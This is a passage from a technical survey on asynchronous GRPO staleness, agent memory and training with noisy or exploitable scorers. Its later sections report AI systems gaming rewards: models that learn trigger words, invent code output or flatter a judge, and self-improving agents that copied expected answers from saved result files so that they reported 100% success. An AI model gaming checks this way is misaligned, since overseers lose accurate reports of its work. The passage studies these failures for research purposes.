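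One way to avoid having a model rewrite an agent's whole memory is to store it as separate items. Each item holds a single strategy, fact or common mistake, with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call extracts lessons from what happened, and another turns them into a few new or revised items. An ordinary program then merges these into the memory, and a separate step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

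This system outperformed the alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. It differed from them in several ways, so these gains can't be credited to itemized storage alone. But storing items separately does limit the damage from one bad update, and it lets an engineer test or undo a single lesson without losing the rest. A count of how often a lesson helped or harmed is still as unreliable as any other small test if it is based on only a few tasks.

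A system that has to rewrite its whole memory at once can keep the old version until the new one passes a test. In the AppWorld case, even a length check would have caught the faulty rewrite, which deleted more than 99% of the text.

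## Training on outputs from an older version of the model

A loop that edits a prompt or a program can finish testing one version before it starts on the next. In large-scale reinforcement learning, this kind of waiting wastes a lot of computing time. Generating answers takes most of the training time, and the answers vary widely in length, so processors that finish their share of a batch sit idle until the longest answer is done.

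Engineers therefore split the work between two groups of processors. One group generates answers with a copy of the model. The other trains the model on answers that have already arrived and periodically sends the new weights to the first group. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that an update on six GPUs took 97.0 seconds when generation and training took turns and 26.2 seconds when they ran at the same time.

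This is faster, but the training data lag behind the model. An answer's *staleness* is the number of updates the model has received since the version that wrote it. If the generators get new weights every S updates and answers never wait in a queue, staleness rises from 0 to S − 1 and then drops back to 0. With S = 16, it averages 7.5.

GRPO partly corrects for the use of outputs from an older version of the model. For each token, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the version that wrote it, and multiplies the token's advantage, A, by this ratio. It also clips the ratio, so a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its ratio rises above a limit, usually 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below a limit, usually 0.8. The correction is incomplete because the ratio doesn't account for changes in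 the probability of the preceding text, and because the average and standard deviation in the formula for A are still calculated from the older version's answers.

### Time spent writing and time spent waiting

An answer can become stale while the model is writing it or while it waits in a queue. Let v be the version that wrote a given token, c the version in training when the answer was finished, and j the version that trains on it. Li and colleagues split the average staleness of the answer's tokens into two parts:

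average of (j − v) = average of (c − v) + (j − c)

Suppose version 10 of the model writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the second half, and the answer is used for training when the model is at version 17. The average token is one version old when the answer is finished and five versions older by the time it is used, so the staleness is 6.

Answers wait longer when the generators produce them faster than training can use them. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average wait is the number of items in the queue divided by the number that leave per update. If each update uses answers to 12 prompts, a backlog of 96 prompts adds about eight updates of staleness to every answer. The backlog has no benefit, because training is already running at full speed.

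Li and colleagues built a filter called PACE (unrelated to the acceptance test of the same name) that discards answers when the backlog exceeds a target. If 120 answers are waiting and the target is 90, it is designed to discard the worst-ranked quarter. The ranking counts waiting time in full, but it discounts staleness that built up while an answer was being written if the newer version of the model gives the existing text similar probabilities. Without this discount, the filter would tend to discard long answers, which often belong to the hardest problems.

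With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 41.1% without staleness, 36.3% with unfiltered stale data and 41.3% with PACE. A version of the filter that counted both kinds of staleness in full reached 39.2%. A version that ignored waiting time reached 36.2%, no better than using no filter, though it used the same rule for how many answers to discard. On a second task, in which a smaller model could run code, the version that ignored waiting time did help, raising accuracy from 29.2% to 44.2%, but PACE reached 47.9%. The filter added about two seconds to each update.

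### The limit on staleness times learning rate

Staleness is measured in updates, but the harm should also depend on how far each update moves the model. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* by varying both the staleness, S, and the learning rate, η. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, using plain GRPO with no extra correction for stale data. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems, with each answer scored right or wrong.

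The table shows the update at which training collapsed, meaning the average reward dropped suddenly and severely. The number in brackets is Sη in millionths. Both models gave the same results.

| S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 (8) | 64 (4) | Stable (1.6) | Stable (0.8) |
| 16 | 32 (16) | 64 (8) | 160 (3.2) | Stable (1.6) |
| 32 | 32 (32) | 64 (16) | 160 (6.4) | 320 (3.2) |

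Every run with Sη at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Song and colleagues then trained the 3B model at S = 32 with four smaller learning rates for about 1,400 updates each. All four runs were stable, including one with Sη = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, so at S = 32 the stability boundary for Sη lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

They conclude that the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/S, though the grid is too coarse to establish this precisely. For the 3B model, this rate is between 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at S = 8 and between 0.8 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ at S = 32. Quadrupling S therefore lowers it by a factor of between 2 and 6, compared with 4 under exact proportionality.

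Among the runs in the table that collapse, those with the same learning rate η collapse at the same update, whatever the value of S, and halving η doubles the time to collapse. In all nine failing configurations, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by η is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The match looks exact partly because Song and colleagues recorded collapse at the first copied version whose answers scored badly, so the times come in multiples of S. Any true value above 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would have produced the same table.

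Song and colleagues ran most configurations only once. For the 3B model at S = 32, they used three random seeds at each of the four learning rates, and at each rate all three runs collapsed at the same recorded time. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of problems with S = 16. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, which again fits a time proportional to 1/η, but with a constant of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. At η = 10⁻⁷ it was still stable after about 800 updates. Because they used only one value of S, this experiment does not show whether the collapse time is independent of S for that model.

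A run can improve for a long time before it collapses. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, the 3B model's reward rose at first, but the run collapsed at update 320. An engineer who saw a collapse at update 160, halved the learning rate and stopped the next run at update 300 would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. A test of stability has to run well past the point where an unstable run would have failed.

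Suppose a team is training one of these Llama models with S = 16 and η = 10⁻⁷, so Sη = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and wants to double S to 32. If it keeps η the same, Sη rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the run collapses at about update 320. Halving η to 5 × 10⁻⁸ brings Sη back to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. An unstable run at that learning rate would fail at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵/(5 × 10⁻⁸) = 640 updates, so the team should test for perhaps 1,300 updates. For another model, the team would first have to measure both constants with a few short runs at high learning rates.

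The change may not be worth making. Halving η roughly halves how far the weights move in each update, so training may need about twice as many updates. And Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) say in *GAC* that a staleness of 16 already gives most systems the full gain in speed.

### Drift or overshoot

In the linear loop with late scores, the limit on the correction size also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the delay. The resemblance is closer still if the linear loop gets a new score only every S rounds. Each of the S updates then removes a fraction k of the same earlier error, so together they act like one immediate correction of size Sk, and the loop settles if Sk is between 0 and 2.

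Above that limit, the linear loop overshoots in alternating directions. Song and colleagues propose a different mechanism for GRPO, in which the model keeps going the same way:

1. Stale data bias the gradient. The bias can grow as the model moves away from the version that wrote the data, and it returns to zero when the generators get new weights.
2. If the bias favours the direction in which the model has been moving, it pushes the model further that way. With a large enough Sη, this push outweighs the random variation between batches and the movement continues from one synchronization to the next.
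3. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A steady push therefore moves the weights at a roughly constant speed per unit of η, however strong the push is.
4. Training collapses when the model has moved so far that the updates no longer improve it. At a constant speed, reaching that distance takes a fixed value of η times the number of updates.

This would explain why S affects whether a run collapses but not when. A larger S makes the drift more likely to sustain itself, but once the drift is at full speed, only η affects how soon the run collapses.

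One source of such a bias is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the older version solved a problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 20% of the time. In a large group, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for the older version and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for the current one. Dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.4 makes the update a third larger than it should be, in the direction that has already raised the success rate. The effect reverses for problems that the model solves more than half the time, and it disappears in groups of two or three answers. Clipping also tends to counteract the drift. The overall bias could therefore reinforce the drift or oppose it, and Song and colleagues have not yet measured which.

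The resemblance to the linear loop supports lowering η when S goes up, but it does not show that GRPO collapses by overshooting, since self-reinforcing drift leads to the same rule. The linear formula also cannot be used to calculate the limit, because it depends on the fraction of the error that each update removes. That fraction is unknown for a language model, and GRPO has no fixed target from which to measure an error. In addition, the linear loop applies a correction calculated for an old state, whereas GRPO calculates a new gradient at the current weights and only the data are old.

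An engineer could distinguish overshooting from drift by comparing the direction in which the weights move in successive groups of S updates. The direction would reverse from one group to the next under overshooting but stay the same under drift. Plotting the distance from the starting weights would also help, because steady drift increases that distance linearly. Song and colleagues list such checks as future work.

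### Other models last longer

The collapse times vary far more between studies than within Song and colleagues' grid. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at η = 10⁻⁶ with a fixed staleness. The run without staleness was stable, and the others collapsed at about these updates:

| Staleness | Update at collapse |
|---|---|
| 8 | 220 |
| 16 | 150 |
| 32 | 130 |

At this learning rate, the Llama models collapsed at update 32 for every S. The Qwen model lasted four to seven times as long, and it collapsed sooner with more staleness. Song and colleagues' theory allows for this if the drift has not reached full speed, because the time to collapse then depends on S as well as η. In Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Stale but Stable*, plain GRPO lasted for more than 420 updates at the same learning rate with S = 8. That model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was much larger, and the training data and batch size were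 also different. All these failures have Sη well above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so they are consistent with the Llama boundary, but the time to collapse has to be calibrated for each model and training setup.

### Aligned gradients as a warning

Xu and colleagues looked for signs of instability by measuring the cosine similarity between each gradient and the one before it. Without staleness, the similarity usually stayed within about 0.05 of zero. With stale data, it rose before the reward fell. At a staleness of 8, it jumped at about update 180, about 40 updates before the collapse. At a staleness of 16, it rose at about update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse.

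Their remedy, Gradient Alignment Control or GAC, responds to the size of this similarity:

- Up to 0.05, it leaves the update alone.
- Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one. At a similarity of 0.2, for example, it multiplies that part by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and keeps the rest.
- From 0.3 upwards, it skips the update.

GAC needs memory for one extra gradient and a few simple calculations per update. At a staleness of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven maths benchmarks with GAC and 48.0% with plain GRPO, compared with 53.8% without staleness. Three other models also came within half a point of their scores without staleness, and GAC remained stable at a staleness of 32.

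Xu and colleagues describe alignment as an early warning sign of collapse and probably a cause of it. GAC's success is some evidence that alignment is a cause, but GAC also lowers the effective learning rate by shrinking and skipping updates, which under the Sη rule would help even if alignment were not a cause.

Song and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the GAC paper, found alignment less useful as a warning. In their runs with high learning rates, alignment was high through much of training. Close to the boundary, at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05 after the first improvement in reward and rose again only shortly before the collapse. Some stable runs also showed alignment for a while early in training, so an alarm based on it could go off when no collapse was coming.

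The two findings can both be right. Xu and colleagues' runs had Sη between 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 32 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2.5 to 10 times the lowest value at which the Llama models collapsed. If the boundary is similar for their model, these runs were far into the unstable region, where Song and colleagues also saw alignment early. The late warning came from runs near the boundary, which an engineer is most likely to mistake for stable.

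Near the boundary, the similarity stayed at about the level where GAC starts to act, so GAC would have done little until shortly before the collapse. Xu and colleagues tested GAC only at η = 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues point out that a small, steady push can be hard to see in the raw gradient but still move the weights, because AdamW scales it up. Low alignment does not show that a run is safe, though a rise in alignment is a good reason to stop the run and inspect it.

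### Adjusting the learning rate or the clipping

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace collapse to a few answers that dominate the update. To correct for staleness, they weight each whole answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Small differences in token probability multiply over a long answer, so if the current model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01<sup>500</sup>, or about 145.

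They measure the problem with the *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted answers would give an equally reliable update:

ESS = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

If 63 of the 64 answers in a batch have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 63, the effective sample size is 126²/(63 + 63²), or about 4. In Huang and colleagues' failed runs, the effective sample size dropped before the reward did.

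Their method, VCPO, makes two changes. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to the share in training without staleness. In this example, if that reference share is 1, the factor is √(4/64) = 0.25. VCPO also changes the baseline, the number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward. Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged but affects how much it varies. GRPO uses the group's average reward. Huang and colleagues calculated the value that minimizes the variation:

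b = Σw<sub>i</sub>²‖g<sub>i</sub>‖²R<sub>i</sub> / Σw<sub>i</sub>²‖g<sub>i</sub>‖²

Here R is an answer's reward, w is its weight and g is the gradient of its log-probability. The answers that could disturb the update most therefore have the most influence on the baseline b. Calculating b first and the update afterwards would double the time for this part of training. VCPO instead keeps two running totals in a single pass and combines them at the end. This makes each training step 19% longer and uses 14% more memory.

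Even with this overhead, VCPO trained Qwen2.5-7B in fewer GPU-hours than training without staleness did:

| Task | Maximum staleness | Accuracy without staleness | Accuracy with VCPO | GPU-hours without staleness | GPU-hours with VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| Competition maths | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| Maths with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

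Part of the saving in the last row comes from stopping after 220 updates instead of 300. Per update, VCPO used a little over half as many GPU-hours.

A fixed, lower learning rate worked less well than VCPO, which lowers the rate only for unreliable batches. On competition maths, cutting η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ limited the collapse, consistent with the Sη rule, but the model learned more slowly and ended less accurate. VCPO remained stable up to a maximum staleness of 128, although the speed gain levelled off at 10.

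Yang and colleagues change the clipping instead. Their method, SAT, takes the absolute value of the logarithm of each token's probability ratio and finds the 90th percentile across the batch. For tokens above that threshold, it narrows the clipping range on the side where the ratio has already moved. Suppose the threshold is 0.03 and a token's log ratio is 0.06, twice as large. SAT divides the usual allowance of 0.2 by 1 + 2² = 5, so the upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04. The token's ratio is about 1.06, so the update can no longer push it higher but can still bring it back towards 1. SAT adds almost no computation because training already calculates these ratios.

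This method responds to the actual mismatch between the two models, which can be large even when staleness is low. Generation and training use different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the two programs may choose different parts. Under plain GRPO, the logged mismatch was only 7% higher at S = 8 than at S = 1. Reusing the generator's choice of parts during training nearly halved the mismatch at S = 1 but doubled it at S = 8.

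Yang and colleagues tested SAT only at S = 1 and S = 8. At S = 8, plain GRPO and GSPO, a variant that uses one ratio for each whole answer, collapsed, but the SAT versions did not. Several runs without SAT that reused the generator's choices or limited large ratios also avoided collapse. The best SAT run scored 34.8% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and the same setup without SAT scored 33.1%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about half a problem. Each score comes from that run's best checkpoint.

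| Method | What it changes | Extra cost | Highest staleness setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Which finished answers enter training | About 8% more time per update | 8 |
| GAC | The part of the gradient that repeats the previous one | Memory for one gradient | 32 |
| VCPO | The learning rate and the baseline | 19% more time per training step, 14% more memory | 128 |
| SAT | The clipping limits for the most mismatched tenth of tokens | Almost none | 8 |

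The studies define staleness differently, so the last column is not a ranking of the methods. GAC's tests used data of a fixed age. VCPO's limit of 128 is a maximum, and its batches mixed newer and older answers.

A remedy that works in one system can also fail in another. M2PO, an earlier method, excludes the tokens with the most extreme ratios. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it raised average accuracy from 36.3% to 38.8%. In Huang and colleagues' system, at a maximum staleness of 12, it sometimes excluded nearly every token and training collapsed. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause was their mixture of newer and older answers, since M2PO's original tests appear to have used data of a single age.

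## Training on scores that are sometimes wrong

Stale data can make training collapse even if every score is right. In practice, some scores are wrong because tests miss bugs, answer checkers reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and model judges accept convincing mistakes. Random errors mostly slow training down, but errors that a model can learn to trigger can make the model worse, even if they are rare at the start.

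A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the scorer passes, and a *false failure* is a right answer that it fails. Youden's index, J, is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If a scorer passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. A perfect scorer has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

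### Why the sign of J sets the direction

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects training with GRPO. In the simplest version of its model, each answer to a prompt is either right or wrong. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that pass, and b the share of wrong answers that pass, so J = a − b.

1. The average score is q = ap + b(1 − p), which equals b + Jp.
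2. Right answers therefore score J(1 − p) above the average, and wrong answers score Jp below it.
3. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which in a large group is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
4. Suppose that a single adjustable number z sets the odds of a right answer, so that p/(1 − p) = e<sup>z</sup>. Raising z slightly raises the log-probability of right answers in proportion to 1 − p and lowers that of wrong answers in proportion to p. Weighting each effect by its advantage and its frequency gives the average push on z: p(1 − p)·J(1 − p)/σ + (1 − p)p·Jp/σ = p(1 − p)·J/σ.
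5. The share p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z. With learning rate η, this gives

rate of change of p = η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. If J is zero, accuracy changes only at random.

Under this equation, accuracy approaches 100% for every positive J, so noise changes the speed of training but not its end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as long as training with perfect scores. (One of their formulas makes the speed proportional to 1/J, but their main equation implies that the time is.) The slowdown is larger than that late in training, because σ changes too. If the scorer misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, the equation predicts that accuracy will take 2.4 times as long to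 rise from 50% to 90% as it would with perfect scores, and almost five times as long to rise from 50% to 99%.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every score is a pass or a fail.
- Errors depend only on whether the answer is right. All wrong answers to a prompt have the same chance of passing, however different they are.
- The model already gets the prompt right sometimes. If p is zero, it stays zero.
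- Updates are small and use fresh answers.
- Nothing else pulls on the model. Many systems add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference version, usually the starting one. Rad and colleagues show that accuracy then settles short of 100%, at a level that depends on J, so noise does change the end point.

### Testing the rule on code

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 updates, with no KL penalty. They flipped the test results at random and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The last column gives the speed the equation predicts at that accuracy, relative to training with perfect scores.

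| False-pass rate | False-failure rate | J | Accuracy after training | Gain relative to perfect scores | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −1.58 | −0.07 |

The sign rule holds, but the predicted speeds are only roughly right, partly because the prediction treats all problems as equally hard. At J = 0.3, false passes did more harm than false failures. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly errors fade late in training, but that part of their theory predicts that the scorer with no false failures would do better. The better explanation is that, when accuracy is low, σ is much larger if most wrong answers pass.

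At J = −0.1, the model lost almost all its ability, although the equation predicts a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that hit the length limit. Their software scores such answers as failures, which would have pushed J even lower.

These runs cannot show whether noise changes the end point. After 1,410 updates, accuracy still depended strongly on J, and no run was near 100%.

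In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 others. The model scored 0.487 before this training, and training with correct scores raised this to a peak of 0.900. In the main experiment, when noise affected a group of 16 answers, it reversed every test result in the group. In separate runs across a grid of error rates, all the passes in a group could be turned into failures by one random decision, and all the failures into passes by another.

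| False-pass and false-failure rate | J | Peak score, results reversed (3 or 4 runs) | Peak score, separate decisions (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.781 (average of 2 runs) |

At 50%, J is zero, yet the grid's score of 0.781 is far above the untrained model's 0.487. Many early answers ran out of space before finishing, and an answer without a proper code block lost 0.25 points, a penalty the noise did not affect. The model could therefore gain a lot just by learning to finish and format its code, so the higher score doesn't show that it learned to program from random scores.

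The penalty also helps explain why the two columns differ. With separate decisions at 50%, half of the groups have identical test scores, so the model can learn only formatting from them. When the noise reverses the results instead, the test scores still differ, but the differences are in the wrong direction half the time.

The peak also depends on how the errors cluster. Reversing the scores of 10% of whole groups lowered it from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing the scores of 10% of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, even though J is 0.8 in both cases. Reversing a whole group flips the comparison between its answers but keeps it consistent, whereas individual errors make it inconsistent.

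The evidence on random errors in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, broadly fits the sign rule. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the scores reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. But in the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still positive at 0.4. Another study, which used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, found that random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

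Accuracy can also rise when the scores contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random scores and 29.1 from correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. Some researchers think training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Others think the model had already seen the benchmark, because it could complete the text of more than half the problems when given the first 60%. A control run with random scores shows how much of a gain would have happened without informative scores. Such controls matter because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

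### How a rare error can take over

The sign rule assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that a model's answers are of three kinds:

- 50% are correct, and 80% of these pass.
- 49% are plainly wrong, and 5% of these pass.
- 1% are persuasively wrong, and 90% of these pass.

Each round, training multiplies the share of each kind by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. This is simpler than GRPO but, like GRPO, it favours whatever the scorer passes.

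| Round | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasively wrong | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 92.3% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 76.0% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 80.0% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 0.02% | 2.8% | 80.3% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 93.9% | 0% | 6.1% | 80.6% | −0.10 |
| 20 | 82.6% | 0% | 17.4% | 81.7% | −0.10 |
| 34 | 47.7% | 0% | 52.3% | 85.2% | −0.10 |
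| 50 | 12.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 88.8% | −0.10 |

Accuracy peaks in round 3 and falls below half in round 34, while the pass rate rises throughout. An engineer who watched only the scores would therefore miss the decline in accuracy.

The scorer never changes, but J falls because training removes the errors that the scorer catches, and soon nearly all the remaining errors are ones it misses. At any moment, accuracy is rising if J is positive and falling if J is negative, but the initial value of J does not predict its value ten rounds later.

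If the persuasive answers start at 0.1% instead of 1%, the decline comes later, but accuracy still falls below half in round 53. Taking a majority of several votes from the same judge would average out random error and slow the decline but not stop it, because persuasive answers would still pass more often than correct ones.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific errors to an otherwise perfect scorer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums of long decimal numbers, whose answers they could check exactly. Random errors delayed learning. Marking correct answers wrong when they used a common formatting symbol also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the symbol.

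False passes that the models could trigger had worse effects. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a scorer that made no errors. When the scorer passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early and ended at 64.3%. The model's reasoning was still mostly sound, with the word added to it. When the scorer passed any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6% because the model wrote code and then made up the code's output.

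Egashira and colleagues predicted the outcome by calculating the average advantage that a perfect scorer would give to outputs containing the trigger. If this average is positive, the trigger tends to accompany good answers, and rewarding it leads to a plateau because soon every answer passes and the model has nothing to learn from. If the average is negative and the trigger is common from the start, accuracy collapses. If the average is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to disappear before it does much harm.

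Their results also show that starting error rates can mislead in both directions. One scorer passed wrong answers that were within a set distance of the true value, above or below. Passing wrong answers on only one side removed some false passes but made the results worse, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers. Another scorer failed every correct answer written in English, so J was close to zero at first. Both models still learned, with Qwen switching to Chinese and OLMo inserting repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

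Errors planted in a judge don't always affect training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in model judges. Training never exploited two of them and began to exploit the other six after 68 to 478 steps, so a test run that stopped at step 60 would have missed all six.

### Reward hacking in revision and training

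*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. It can happen without any change to a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays five times each. The same model, with different instructions, judged the essays, giving feedback and a score from 1 to 10. Three people also graded every version using the same criteria.

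The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last revision the human scores fell. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to those of the human graders. The gap between the judge and the human graders was statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not when one saw a single round and the other saw three. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

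Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school maths questions, judge its own answers and train on its preferences. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem first, to leave room for error. After training, the judge passed 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

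Other judges also passed a larger share of the model's wrong answers after one round of training. The table gives this share and J for each judge, before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed, before | After | J, before | J, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
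| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

J stayed positive for every judge, but accuracy did not rise. This is weaker evidence against the sign rule than it seems, because training on perfect scores raised accuracy by only about three points in the same setup. The collapse in J is the clearer result.

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy can be largest on hard tasks, where the model is wrong more often. The gap equals b(1 − p) − p(1 − a), where p is the accuracy, a is the share of right answers that pass, and b is the share of wrong answers that pass. It can't exceed 1 − p, the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the models reason first, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

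Selection alone can have the same effect. Zhou had a Qwen3-1.7B judge choose the best of 16 programs that the same model had written. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points for the chosen one. The chosen programs passed their tests only slightly more often than single programs, 29% of the time compared with 27%.

An agent with access to files can bypass the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that found saved result files and copied the expected answers from them. On six sets of tests, reported success was 100% in the affected runs, compared with between 35.3% and 88.9% in clean runs.

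A better judge does not make up for scoring instructions that leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria during training. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the original. When given the list, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the list left out, such as precision and conciseness.

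### Errors the scorer cannot see

Errors that a scorer misses don't appear in any statistic based on its scores. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using a system designed to save money. A cheap model answers each question, and a judge accepts or rejects the answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the cheap model trains on the replacements.

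With Qwen2.5-7B as the cheap model and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system's estimate of its error rate on grade-school maths stayed at about 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. The system made this estimate by running the same judge again on the delivered answers. The judge had already passed the accepted answers once, so only the replacements could fail. The estimate did not show that training was making the cheap model worse. This was a single training run, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

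The false-pass rate also rose with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter one, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. A false-pass rate measured early in training may therefore underestimate the later rate, even if the model never learns to exploit the judge.

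Rajput and colleagues also calculate how much error such a loop would leave if its training worked. Suppose a share q<sub>0</sub> of answers is wrong at the start, and the judge accepts a share β<sub>0</sub> of those wrong answers. Accepted errors never enter the training data, so the loop has no direct way to reduce them, and a share q<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub> of all answers stays wrong. For example, if 40% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts a quarter of them, 10% of all answers stay wrong.

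The true figure may be lower, because learning to avoid visible errors can also fix some invisible ones. In a simulation where training helped, q<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub> was 33% and the error rate settled at 25%, while the system's estimate was below 5%. None of the real training runs improved the cheap model, so this limit hasn't been tested in practice.

A stronger judge catches more errors but costs more to use. On difficult maths problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the cheap model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so the system used the stronger, more expensive model on nearly half of the questions.

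### Making the check more independent

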